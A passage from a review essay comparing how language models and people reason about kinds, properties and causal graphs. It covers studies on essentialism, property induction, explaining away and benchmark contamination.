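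GPT-4's success is harder to dismiss, but it is not conclusive. A similarity model could produce much the same pattern by giving low fixed weights to history and goal and high ones to structure and action. Screening off requires the weight of history to depend on what else one knows, so a low fixed weight is not enough. HIPE theory predicts that history matters a good deal when a story leaves the structure unclear, but Musker and Pavlick did not test GPT-4 on stories that leave the structure out.

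Their second experiment doesn't fill this gap. It compromised the object's history, the goal or both, and kept the structure and action intact. Each change lowered GPT-4's ratings a little, and both together lowered them further, as they did for people. If structure and action fully screened off history and goal, the ratings would not have changed. The drop may still be consistent with causal reasoning, because "thick cloth" leaves the cloth's exact absorbency open, and a designed object probably works better than an accidental one. But a similarity model would also produce small penalties that add up.

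The stories with a spoiled history do present the same object with a different past, and GPT-4 handled them as people did. But people's answers about a mop hardly depend on its past, so a model that ignored history altogether would give almost the same answers. For Keil's raccoon, history determines their answer. One would want to see the same model give both responses before crediting it with knowing when history matters, and neither study provides that.

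### Had the models already read the tests?

Psychologists have been retelling the raccoon story since 1989, so it probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with the correct answer. The mop stories have also been available since 2004, and Rose and Nichols put their second paper on an open archive in January 2020, three years before the tests on GPT-3 came out. OpenAI has not published the texts it used to train these models, so outsiders can't check which of the stories were included.

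Exposure to the tests in training would help explain a high score, but not a low one. GPT-3 scored 49 percent on Keil's stories, the most famous of the set, and up to 75 percent on the less famous stories about purpose. If these scores came mainly from memory, GPT-3 should have scored higher on Keil's stories. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because a small model may retain little of its training text.

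The chicken and worm stories were new, but Zhang and colleagues adapted their wording from the story of the bee that scientists turn into a spider. A model trained on the bee story and people's answers to it could repeat the pattern of those answers when given the chicken story.

To answer the mop questions from memory, GPT-4 would need to have memorised the stories, recognise each version, and have learned which changes lower which ratings. It could have picked up the general idea from summaries of the theory, which say that structure and action matter most. But I think it more likely answered from ordinary knowledge about cloth, plastic and water, which also comes from text but applies to far more than these fifteen stories.

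The problem gets worse with time because Musker and Pavlick openly published all fifteen stories, along with the predictions and results. Anyone who repeats the experiment word for word on a newer model will learn less from it, since the model may remember the answers. New stories should include some in which the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the cloth got stuck to the stick in the attic because someone had spilled varnish there, and the varnish has since dried. The object is still thick cloth on a stick, but its history is now a good reason to expect that it won't soak up water. A model that used the causal graph would recognize this, unlike one that had learned "history hardly matters for mops".

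### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Keil's task, or of either of these studies, on language models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 are many generations old, and their failures are very weak evidence about current models. I expect any leading model today would answer "raccoon", but nobody has published how the answer changes when the animal stays the same and its history varies.

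The closest recent work is on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Much of the work on how these models name things uses ordinary pictures, in which things look like what they are. For example, *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) found that two open models tend to choose the same level of description as people, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or the name of a breed.

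Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, made pictures of 90 things. A third were familiar, a third were hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and a third were invented. They gave each thing a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then changed the pictures in up to twenty steps, for example by removing parts or deforming the shape, and asked five models and 30 people whether the original and the altered picture could both have that name.

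Adding or removing parts and changing the shape lowered both the models' and people's ratings more than changing the colour or texture did. But the models kept rating the name as acceptable for much longer. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3 out of 7, while most models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

In a transformation task, a model that keeps calling a badly deformed object by its old name could be judging by more than appearance, or it could simply tend to agree. Tür and colleagues tested this by showing one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects and asking the same question. It gave a rating of 6 in 30 percent of cases, so a tendency to agree explains some of its use of the old name.

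By the last step, people rated the invented things about two points lower than the familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings differed little between the two. Tür and colleagues think this fits essentialism in people, while the models seem mostly to track visual similarity. That is possible, but the human result has a simpler explanation. People have seen chairs of many shapes but only one picture of each invented thing, so a similarity model with the same experience would also rate altered chairs higher than altered invented things. Unlike in Keil's task, the pictures come with no account of what caused the changes, so the study tests how much a thing's appearance can change before its name no longer applies.

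A second study, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes the process of change. It adapts the psychologist Jean Piaget's conservation tasks, in which a child sees water poured into a glass of a different shape and says whether the amount has changed. The researchers tested 112 models on frames from videos in which something comes to look different but its number, length, volume or size stays the same. Each video had a matching control with the same objects, in which the quantity did change.

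The best model got about 69 percent of the questions right and the worst about 20 percent, while guessing would give 33 percent. Six people averaged 98 percent on a sample of the questions. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (correlation −0.51), which suggests that many had a default answer. When Luo and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if a model got both halves right, 82 of the 112 models scored under 10 percent.

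These tasks test quantities, not kinds, so a model might fail them and still judge correctly that surgery can't turn a raccoon into a skunk. It might also fail because it tracks events poorly across video frames, which wouldn't affect its answers about a written story. But matched controls would improve Keil's task too. Without them, a model that answers "It's still a raccoon" after every story gets full marks on the animals. The control could be a story in which the doctors' assistant lets the raccoon escape and puts a real skunk in its cage. The animal in the cage would look the same in both stories, but it would be a raccoon only in the original.

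## Whether models separate what makes a kind from what usually goes with it

Surgery stories test which features an animal can lose without changing kind. Researchers can also ask which features of an ordinary object are principled, meaning that the object has them because of the kind of thing it is. Wings are a principled feature of airplanes, while carrying passengers is only a statistical one, because most airplanes do it but a cargo plane is just as much an airplane.

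Hu and colleagues brought out the difference by adding a few words to a sentence. People rated statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), either on their own or with a reason attached:

| Statement | On its own | With "because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The added reason lowered the rating for wings by 0.3 points and for passengers by 1.2. The full study had 208 statements and 84 raters, who also judged how common each property was and how strongly it indicated the kind. No one rated both the short and long versions of a statement, so raters could not adjust an earlier answer.

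### Holding prevalence constant

Principled properties also tend to be more common than statistical ones, so a model that tracks only how common properties are can appear to distinguish them. Suppose that 80 of 100 principled properties are very common and the other 20 fairly common, while 30 of 100 statistical properties are very common and 70 fairly common. A model that gives every very common property a 3 and every fairly common one a 1 will average 2.6 for the principled properties and 1.6 for the statistical ones. But the difference disappears if we compare only equally common properties, because the very common ones all score 3 and the fairly common ones all score 1.

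Hu and colleagues made this kind of comparison by using a regression to test whether a rating helps predict a property's type when its prevalence is already known. People's "because" ratings predicted the type almost as well after controlling for prevalence as before.

The researchers then tested six small language models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT and GPT-2, with 11 to 125 million parameters. They measured the cosine similarity between each model's vectors for the thing ("airplanes") and the property ("have wings"). In all six models, things were closer to their principled properties than to their statistical ones, but controlling for prevalence removed nearly all the difference.

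Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which can answer questions, the same "because" statements as the human raters. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted the type of property (t = 2.05, where t is the size of an effect divided by its standard error), while GPT-4's predicted it clearly (t = 5.18). They conclude that a system can in principle learn the distinction from language alone, which sceptics had thought impossible for an associative learner.

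GPT-4's result supports that conclusion, but the contrast with the small models is hard to interpret because the measure changed along with the models. BERT's test left out the phrase "because they are airplanes", which is what leads people to rate wings and passengers differently. It used the cosine between "airplanes" and "have passengers", which is closer to a measure of how strongly the two go together. Some of the jump at GPT-4 may therefore come from the better measure.

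Independent evidence shows that the measure can matter this much. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* used two measures on the same six open models, with generic statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The models' ratings of how acceptable the statements were correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84. The probabilities they gave to the rest of each statement, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes", correlated with people's ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46. These are probabilities, not cosines, but they show that an indirect measure can make a model look much less like people than its answers do.

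The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is cleaner because both got the same questions. When Hu and colleagues compared the principled and statistical statements about each thing, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 and GPT-4's at 0.61. The control for prevalence remains a worry because 84 people rated 26 statements each, so every prevalence figure is an average of only about ten guesses. If GPT-4 estimates prevalence more accurately than those raters did, some of its apparent ability to identify principled properties could still come from information about prevalence.

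### Properties that are characteristic but less common

A harder test uses statements for which prevalence is misleading. Laying eggs is part of what ducks are like as a kind, even though only some ducks do it, since drakes and ducklings don't. Most cars have radios, but they just happen to have them. A model that relies on prevalence should wrongly treat having a radio as more central to cars than laying eggs is to ducks.

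*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* includes twelve statements of each sort from a 2013 study by Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues. People estimated the properties' average prevalence at 69 percent for statements like the one about ducks and 74 percent for those like the one about cars. The paper tests twelve models by asking each, in the same words, how characteristic each property is of its kind. All twelve rated principled properties in general as more characteristic than other properties. On the harder comparison, with each model's own prevalence estimates controlled for, seven of the twelve still rated the properties in the duck statements as more characteristic.

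The two models that reason before answering, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, separated the groups by more than 3 points on a seven-point scale. The other five that passed separated them by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Size doesn't explain which models passed, because Mistral-7B did and Llama-3.1-70B, with ten times as many parameters, didn't. But each group had only twelve statements, so a model could make the distinction and still miss statistical significance.

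This task was easier than the one Hu and colleagues set because the question described characteristic properties as ones a kind is disposed to have "whether or not every member does", which is close to an instruction to ignore prevalence. Several models also rated dangerous properties, such as carrying malaria for mosquitoes, as characteristic. Prasada and colleagues don't count these properties as principled, so for those models "characteristic" may partly mean "distinctive".

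The models also apply the distinction when the prompt doesn't mention it. When asked whether "Canadians are right-handed" is an acceptable sentence, most of the larger models reject it, as people do, although they also answer that most Canadians are right-handed. A model that judged sentences by frequency would accept it. Similarly, the models answer that most engineers are male but reject "Engineers are male". This example is weaker evidence because developers train models to avoid stereotypes, so a model could learn to reject such sentences without distinguishing what makes a kind from what usually goes with it.

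Together, these results count against the claim that networks represent only how often things go together. They don't show that a model represents why airplanes have wings, because it could have learned the distinction from the phrases people use. Asking models about defects, as Prasada's group did with children, would help, but neither study did this. Someone who understands the connection should say that an airplane with no wings can't fly and needs repair, while one with no passengers may just be parked.

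### Extending a property to another kind

Property induction tests whether a model can use what it knows about kinds to make a new guess, such as whether sparrows share an unfamiliar property of robins. Psychologists often call the property just "property P" so that nobody can look up the answer.

In 1990, Daniel Osherson and his colleagues described a set of regularities in how people guess whether a property of one kind of thing extends to another. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022), in *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, tested GPT-3 on eleven of them. They told it, for example, that dogs have property P, asked whether bears have it, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". GPT-3 reproduced six of the eleven to some degree. It did best where similarity is enough to give the answer, as when a property of robins and bluejays extends more readily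 to sparrows than to geese. It showed no sign of the diversity effect, in which people treat hippos and hamsters together as better evidence about all mammals than hippos and rhinos.

Han and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had trouble with inferences that need some theoretical understanding, such as an idea of why varied evidence is better. The division is less tidy than that, because GPT-3 did reproduce one effect that they class as theory-based. A formula that Osherson and his colleagues proposed also reproduces all eleven effects without any causal theory:

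strength = α × (similarity of the conclusion to the nearest premise) + (1 − α) × coverage

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of a category and the premise most similar to it, where the category is the smallest one that contains everything mentioned. Hippos and hamsters cover the mammals better than hippos and rhinos do, because most small mammals are more like a hamster than like a rhino. The formula needs only similarities and a list of which categories contain which, so a model could show all these effects without any beliefs about what causes animals to share properties.

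The researchers also applied this formula to similarities from GPT-3's own vectors. For arguments about a particular species, the results correlated with people's rankings at 0.92, nearly as high as the 0.95 obtained with human similarity ratings. For arguments about all mammals, the correlation was 0.49 with GPT-3's vectors and 0.87 with human ratings. GPT-3's direct answers matched people's rankings much less closely for both kinds of argument. So the encoded concepts contained information that was missing from the concepts in use, and testing only one of them would have been misleading.

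Han and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT and four sizes of GPT-2, and found no relation between size and agreement with people. The year before GPT-4 was released, they therefore doubted that a bigger model would do better.

### When one more example weakens the case

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 110 people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, asking which argument in each pair was stronger. The table shows in how many of these three areas people and GPT-4 reliably preferred the argument that Osherson's account predicts. The examples come from the original 1990 work.

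| Effect | Predicted to be stronger | Predicted to be weaker | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and bluejays, so sparrows | Robins and bluejays, so geese | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | Robins, so all birds | Penguins, so all birds | 3 | 3 |
| More premises | Sparrows, eagles and hawks, so all birds | Sparrows and eagles, so all birds | 3 | 3 |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters, so all mammals | Hippos and rhinos, so all mammals | 0 | 2 |
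| Non-monotonicity, whole category | Crows and peacocks, so all birds | Crows, peacocks and rabbits, so all birds | 3 | 2 |
| Non-monotonicity, one kind | Flies, so bees | Flies and orangutans, so bees | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 responded mostly to superficial features, such as the order of the arguments. GPT-4 showed nearly every pattern that people reliably showed. It also showed the diversity effect, which had seemed to require theory, although the human participants did not.

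The last two rows are the exception. Premise non-monotonicity means that adding a true premise makes an argument weaker. If flies have property P, bees quite possibly have it too, since P may be something that insects have. When people learn that orangutans also have P, they become less confident about bees. GPT-4's responses favored the argument with the added premise in all three subject areas, and its written reasoning often relied on the idea that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

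That idea is defensible, and whether it gives the right answer here depends on how one believes properties spread across species. Suppose that of every 100 unfamiliar properties found in flies, 50 belong to all insects and to nothing else, 5 belong to all animals, and 45 are scattered, each with a 20 percent chance of appearing in any other species. The chance that bees have a given property is then (50 + 5 + 9) ÷ 100, or 64 percent. If orangutans have it too, the 50 insect properties are ruled out, leaving the 5 animal properties and about 9 of the scattered ones. The chance for bees then falls to (5 + 1.8) ÷ 14, or 49 percent.

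Now suppose that 15 of the 100 belong only to insects and 40 belong to all animals. The chance for bees again starts at 64 percent, but adding the orangutan raises it to (40 + 1.8) ÷ 49, or 85 percent. People's answers make sense if they think few properties are common to all animals and many are common to one branch. GPT-4 presumably has a good deal of information about how species inherit properties from shared ancestors, but it seems to have applied a general rule about evidence instead.

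Han and colleagues give a different explanation, which also accounts for the rabbit. People tend to assume that whoever supplies the premises is trying to be helpful. A helpful speaker who wanted to show that all birds have a property would mention crows and peacocks, but would have no reason to mention rabbits. So the rabbit suggests that the property isn't tied to being a bird. On this view, GPT-4's answers didn't take into account why those particular facts were given. The researchers leave open whether people or GPT-4 reasoned better.

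GPT-4's success makes the doubt about scale out of date, but it doesn't show that scale made the difference. GPT-4 also had further training on human feedback. Han and colleagues chose the best of four prompts for it and had it write down its reasoning before answering, whereas GPT-3 had to answer yes or no. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of Osherson's effects. GPT-4 did less well when the researchers asked it to rate the strength of single arguments, and its ratings of arguments from one species to all mammals didn't correlate with people's.

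Questions for which causal knowledge and similarity lead to different answers would be more informative than any of these. People think rabbits are more likely to share a property of carrots than carrots are to share a property of rabbits, because rabbits eat carrots and might absorb something from them. Similarity can't explain this, since it is the same in both directions. People's answers also depend on the kind of property. They are more willing to infer that sharks share an anatomical property with goldfish than with wolves, but they show no such preference for behaviour, presumably because wolves and sharks both hunt. Han and colleagues tried only a handful of such cases. GPT-4 seemed sensitive to causal links like the one between carrots and rabbits, but often didn't adjust its answers to the kind of property.

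### Induction from invented facts

A model that has read about robins and sparrows may also have read about what they share. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this by inventing eight things, with names like "ruper", and their properties. They arranged the things in a family tree, in which things on the same branch shared more properties. They then mixed sentences that stated these properties, but never mentioned the tree, into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2.

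The models extended new properties along the tree's branches anyway. After learning that a "bisder" had a new property, a model gave a higher probability to a "ruper" having it if the two were neighbours on the tree. This preference vanished when the researchers left out the shared properties that defined the branches. The added training contained no questions, feedback or psychology papers, so next-word prediction is enough to produce property induction.

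This is good evidence that models generalise, but it is also consistent with similarity structure. Rogers and McClelland's small network also grouped things by shared properties. Nothing in the invented world caused anything else, so the models had no causal relations to learn.

Contrary to the usual trend, larger models showed weaker induction when given the same amount of added text, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a big model can memorise each fact separately before it needs the categories, and they found that larger Pythia models did memorise faster. More ordinary training beforehand made induction stronger. Since larger commercial models usually also train on more text, the effects of size and training are hard to separate outside an experiment like this one.

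### Knowing what a usual feature depends on

Someone who knows why airplanes are fast also knows that the colour of an airplane makes no difference to its speed and that a broken engine does. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, turned this into a test. They collected 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow, and measured how strongly a model expected the feature in five kinds of sentence:

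- **Strengthening:** "Airplanes with strong engines are fast"
- **Plain:** "Airplanes are fast"
- **Irrelevant:** "Red airplanes are fast"
- **Weakening:** "Airplanes with broken engines are fast"
- **Contradictory:** "Slow airplanes are fast"

The score is the log-probability of the feature word minus that of the model's most likely next word, so a score of 0 means the feature word was the model's first choice. If a model has flexible knowledge, its scores should fall from the top of the list to the bottom, with the plain and irrelevant sentences scoring about the same. Mun and colleagues checked each neighbouring pair in the list for ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

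| Expected order | Share of cases in which models got it right |
|---|---|
| Strengthening above plain | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| Plain at least about equal to irrelevant | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Irrelevant above weakening | 45% to 58%, with no clear effect of size |
| Weakening above contradictory | 10% to 24% |

The third row matters most here. These models were about as likely to predict "fast" after "airplanes with broken engines" as after "red airplanes". They had learned that airplanes are fast without reliably learning what their speed depends on.

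The last row is far below chance, most likely because word association outweighs meaning. "Slow" and "fast" are opposites that often occur together, so "slow" may make "fast" more likely even though "fast" makes the sentence absurd.

These figures warrant caution. The score measures what word is likely to come next, and people seldom write sentences like "Airplanes with strong engines are fast", even when they are true. Some of the test sentences are also odd, such as one about pigs under red lights that is meant to weaken the link between pigs and pink. And these are base models, which have not been trained to answer questions. A current assistant would surely say that a broken engine slows an airplane down. The study is better evidence about what models learn in pretraining than about what deployed models can work out.

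Mun and colleagues also looked at whether the training text about each pair just repeated the claim, described individual examples, mentioned exceptions, or described circumstances in which the feature does or doesn't hold. Models tended to do worse on pairs where the text mostly repeated the claim, such as hamsters and being nocturnal, and better on pairs where it described circumstances, such as scissors and being dangerous. But the correlations were weak, and most were not statistically significant.

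To test for causation, they trained a small model with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Into these they inserted two invented facts, that "valins" are poor and that "pezzdens" are fast, and they varied how the stories conveyed them:

| Stories that convey the fact by | Strengthening above plain | Plain at least about equal to irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating it | 3% | 90% |
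| Giving circumstances | 62% | 35% |

A model trained only on repetitions of "pezzdens are fast" kept that belief firmly, but a new engine almost never raised its confidence that a pezzden was fast. A model trained on text about circumstances responded to the engine more often, but irrelevant details, such as the pezzden being blue, usually raised its confidence too. A model trained on stories about unexplained exceptions scored worst overall and nearly lost the original belief.

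A mixture of all the kinds of story did best, though it scored only 51 percent overall. We can't conclude much from the size of the advantage, because the test used two invented facts and one small model. The pattern is more useful because it suggests that a model can learn the same fact either as a fixed association or as something that varies with circumstances, depending on whether the text also includes the conditions under which the fact holds.

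## Whether models' judgments follow a causal graph

Knowing that a broken engine slows an airplane requires only one causal link. A causal graph makes a more distinctive prediction when one effect has two possible causes, because learning about one cause should change how likely the other seems. For example, if a man has a runny nose, he is less likely to have flu if there are chopped onions on his kitchen counter, even though onions don't affect viruses.

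Statisticians call a graph with arrows from two causes into one effect a collider. Explaining away is the drop in the probability of one cause when the other turns out to be present. It happens only when people know the effect occurred. Someone who has heard nothing about the man's nose should think flu equally likely whether or not he has been chopping onions, assuming the two are independent. Treating the onions as evidence about flu in that case is a Markov violation.

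A system that represented only which things occur together would tend to get both judgments wrong. Flu occurs with runny noses, and runny noses occur with onions, so the system would rate flu as more likely when onions are present.

### How much one cause should explain away

The usual formula for a collider is the noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and a "leak" covers all the causes nobody has mentioned:

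P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here b is the leak, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The effect is absent only if the leak and every cause that is present fail to produce it.

Suppose half of people have flu, half have been chopping onions, both causes have strength 0.8, and the leak is 0.1. A runny nose then has probability 0.1 with neither cause, 1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.82 with one, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.964 with both. The four combinations of flu and onions are equally common, so for someone with a runny nose:

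P(flu, if no onions) = 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89

P(flu, if onions) = 0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54

The difference of 0.35 is the explaining-away effect. The onions account for the runny nose well enough that the probability of flu falls almost back to its initial value.

The right amount of explaining away depends on the strengths and the leak. With strengths of 0.5 and a leak of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.64 and 0.55, a difference of only 0.09. Someone who thinks runny noses have many other causes should therefore explain away very little.

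### People explain away too little

In 2017, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published the human data that researchers now compare with models' answers. They taught 48 New York University undergraduates about colliders in economics, weather and sociology. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high socio-economic mobility. The students answered eleven questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely low interest in religion is in a society with high mobility and high urbanisation. To limit the influence of prior beliefs, the researchers reversed the variables for some students, so that high urbanisation caused low mobility.

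The students' explaining away came to about 0.09. They also committed Markov violations, judging one cause more likely when the other was present.

The weak explaining away may not be a mistake, because nobody told the students how strong the causes were, and 0.09 is the correct value for the strengths and leak in the second calculation. The Markov violations are harder to justify, because the materials presented the causes as independent.

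Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, removed the doubt about strengths. They showed 51 Chicago undergraduates a collider made of invented physiology facts, then 32 cases from which the students could learn how often each combination occurred. Each correct answer earned 8 cents. The table gives the probability of one cause when the effect is present.

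| The other cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Absent | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Correct answers would have shown explaining away of 0.40, but the students showed none. They treated the causes as independent when they knew nothing about the effect (0.52 against 0.51), so they had learned something from the cases. In another version with more extreme probabilities, people explained away more, but still too little. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that people often explain away, but usually less than they should. Even young children do it when a cause always produces its effect.

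People clearly have causal beliefs, so failing to explain away does not prove that a reasoner lacks them. A learner who has seen the statistics can also succeed without a causal graph. In Rottman and Hastie's 32 cases, the effect and the second cause were both present in ten, and the first cause was present in six of those ten. Anyone who remembered the cases could answer 0.60 without knowing which way the arrows pointed. Rehder and Waldmann's task tests causal reasoning better because the students received only the arrows and had to infer from them how evidence about one cause bears on the other.

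### Models on the same questions

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 language models the eleven questions. They used the original stories and a version that replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, so that models could not rely on prior knowledge about cities or religion. In some prompts they added irrelevant text, such as placeholder Latin or a sentence about interest rates. They asked each model either to give a number immediately or to reason step by step first.

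Most models treated the causes as independent and explained away more strongly than people did. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini-2.5-pro gave much the same pattern of answers under every condition, while the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so only when it reasoned first. Nobody tested people with the random names or the irrelevant text, so it is unclear whether these changes affect models more or less than people.

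*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports results on the original stories for 30 model configurations, some of which were the same model with a different reasoning effort. Of the 30, 27 explained away at least a little, and 24 did so more than people. Eight showed Markov violations when they answered without reasoning first.

Dettki also checked whether one causal graph could account for all of a model's answers. She fitted a noisy-OR network to ten of the eleven judgments, used it to predict the eleventh, and repeated this for each judgment. The predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in people's answers and up to 99 percent of the variation in Gemini-2.5-pro's. A formula that added up positive associations might fit many of the judgments, but it could not produce explaining away, where the presence of one cause makes the other less likely.

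Older models did worse in an earlier study. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly judged one cause more likely when the other was present, and their Markov violations were larger than people's. GPT-3.5's result is consistent with the mop stories, where models of the same generation failed to separate an object's history from its structure.

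### Strong explaining away and missing causes

Ranking models by how much they explain away would be a mistake. The models that explained away strongly without Markov violations had fitted leaks between 0 and 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99, meaning they behaved as if the causes in the prompt were nearly sufficient and there were hardly any others. Dettki and colleagues found the same in most models they tested in 2026, whereas people left more room for unmentioned causes.

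With strengths of 0.95 and a leak of 0.02, explaining away rises to 0.47. But this reasoner is also 98 percent sure that a man with a runny nose and no onions has flu, because it treats other causes, such as colds and hay fever, as very unlikely. Ignoring other causes makes sense in a logic puzzle but would be dangerous in a clinic. The prompts did not specify whether to consider other causes, so models may have read the task as a puzzle more often than students did. Asking both groups the same questions with an explicit instruction about other causes would help settle this.

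One account of the human errors combines causal reasoning with a bias towards typical cases. In Zachary Davis and Rehder's "mutation sampler" (2020), a reasoner starts from a case in which everything is present or everything is absent. The reasoner then changes one variable at a time, keeping changes that the causal graph makes likely, and bases the answer on the cases visited along the way. The answers match the graph if there are enough steps, but after only a few, cases where everything is present or absent together count for too much, which produces both Markov violations and weak explaining away.

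In the early 2025 study, this account fitted the judgments of people and of every model except GPT-4o better than an ordinary causal network did. This is some evidence for the mixed position, since the sampler uses a causal graph but favours typical combinations. A better fit doesn't show that the networks carry out the sampler's steps, and the three models it fitted better are now old.

### Do models need the graph they receive?

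Researchers can check whether a model uses the stated graph by removing it. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) did this with CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Recent models that reason before answering often score above 90 percent.

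Deleting the graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities that the answer depends on lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. In many questions, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. If 60 percent of people who take a drug recover and 40 percent of the others do, "yes, giving the drug helps" is nearly always correct in CLadder, whatever the graph. That comparison can fail in practice, as in the earlier hospital example, where doctors gave a harmful drug mainly to naturally resistant patients.

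A random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 87 percent after training on superficial features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues conclude that leading models most likely learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. They also found that these models scored near chance on CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another group.

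The deletions are strong evidence that models can score high on CLadder without the stated graph. It is less certain that they do so by relying on learned patterns. The random forest scored 79 percent on CounterBench without further training, so language models relying on the same patterns should have done well there too. Some models may also have filled in the missing graph from what they know about drugs and recovery, which would be using stored causal knowledge rather than a shortcut. Deleting the graph only from questions with nonsense names would distinguish these possibilities.

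This problem affects the collider questions less because they contain no probabilities to compare and have no single right answer to memorise. But textbooks describe explaining away, so a model could have learned to rate one cause as less likely when a prompt lists a second cause of the same effect. All eleven questions also concern what follows from observing something, not what would happen if someone intervened.

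Reversing the arrows would be a good control. Suppose the prompt names the same three variables, A, B and C, and uses the same base rate, strengths and leak as in the first flu calculation, but now says that C causes both A and B. The correct pattern changes completely:

| Difference in the probability of A | A and B cause C | C causes A and B |
|---|---|---|
| B present minus B absent, when C is unknown | 0 | 0.52 |
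| B absent minus B present, when C is present | 0.35 | 0 |

A model that follows the arrows should switch from one column to the other. All three studies by Dettki and her colleagues used only colliders, so they did not test whether the models would switch.

### Using a graph and having one

Even perfect performance on these tasks would show only that a model can use a causal structure when someone supplies it. Because the variables have random names, the model cannot have stored anything about them beforehand, so the tasks isolate causal reasoning but don't test how the model's own concepts are structured. A model might handle every collider correctly and still have a concept of a raccoon that is only a list of features, such as a mask and a ringed tail.

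The early 2025 study hints that the models used stored beliefs about cities, interest rates and the weather. For each person and model, Dettki and colleagues estimated how strong the two causes in a story seemed, on a scale from −3 to 3. The two strengths differed by only 0.12 for the average person but by at least 0.45 for every model. The stored beliefs could be knowledge of causes or just stronger associations between some words than others. The 2026 study found no significant differences between the three subject areas in any model's answers, but that comparison would not detect a difference in strength between two causes in the same story.

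Other studies do not provide a graph. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's separate causal claims fit together. The method takes claims about pairs of variables, such as how much one economic indicator affects another, and combines them into the single larger causal model they imply. That model should need fewer hidden common causes than the pairs do on their own. For instance, air pressure is a hidden common cause in a model of only a barometer and a storm, but not in a model that includes all three. Language models' scores on social and economic indicators varied widely and rose strongly with their general ability. More capable models therefore seem to make more coherent causal claims, as one would expect if they stored something like a graph, but they could also have copied those claims from coherent textbooks.

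Models can also assert causal links without good evidence. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested models on 1,000 medical scenarios that gave too little information to establish that a treatment worked. All the models tended to judge the treatment effective anyway. The paper takes this as support for the view that models repeat causal language without understanding it. That inference is weak, because people have causal concepts and are prone to the same error.

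Whether a model applies its causal knowledge can depend on how the question is framed. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business scenarios that contained a correlation but no sound evidence of cause. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion and explained why in 92 to 100 percent of cases. When asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7 to 18 percent. After a one-sentence request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they showed this caution in 71 to 100 percent of the cases where they had not shown it before.

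These models evidently had the relevant knowledge but often didn't express it, as the mixed position would predict. But a human consultant might also leave out the caveats when a client wants a recommendation, so we can't conclude from the missing warnings that the models took the correlation for a cause.

The airplane test comes closer to testing ordinary concepts, because it never states what speed depends on. Its scores might have measured only which word tends to come next. However, Mun and colleagues also had another language model judge the models' free continuations of such sentences, and its judgments agreed closely with the probability scores (a correlation of 0.88). The scoring is therefore less likely to explain why the base models failed to take account of a broken engine.

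### The missing categorisation test

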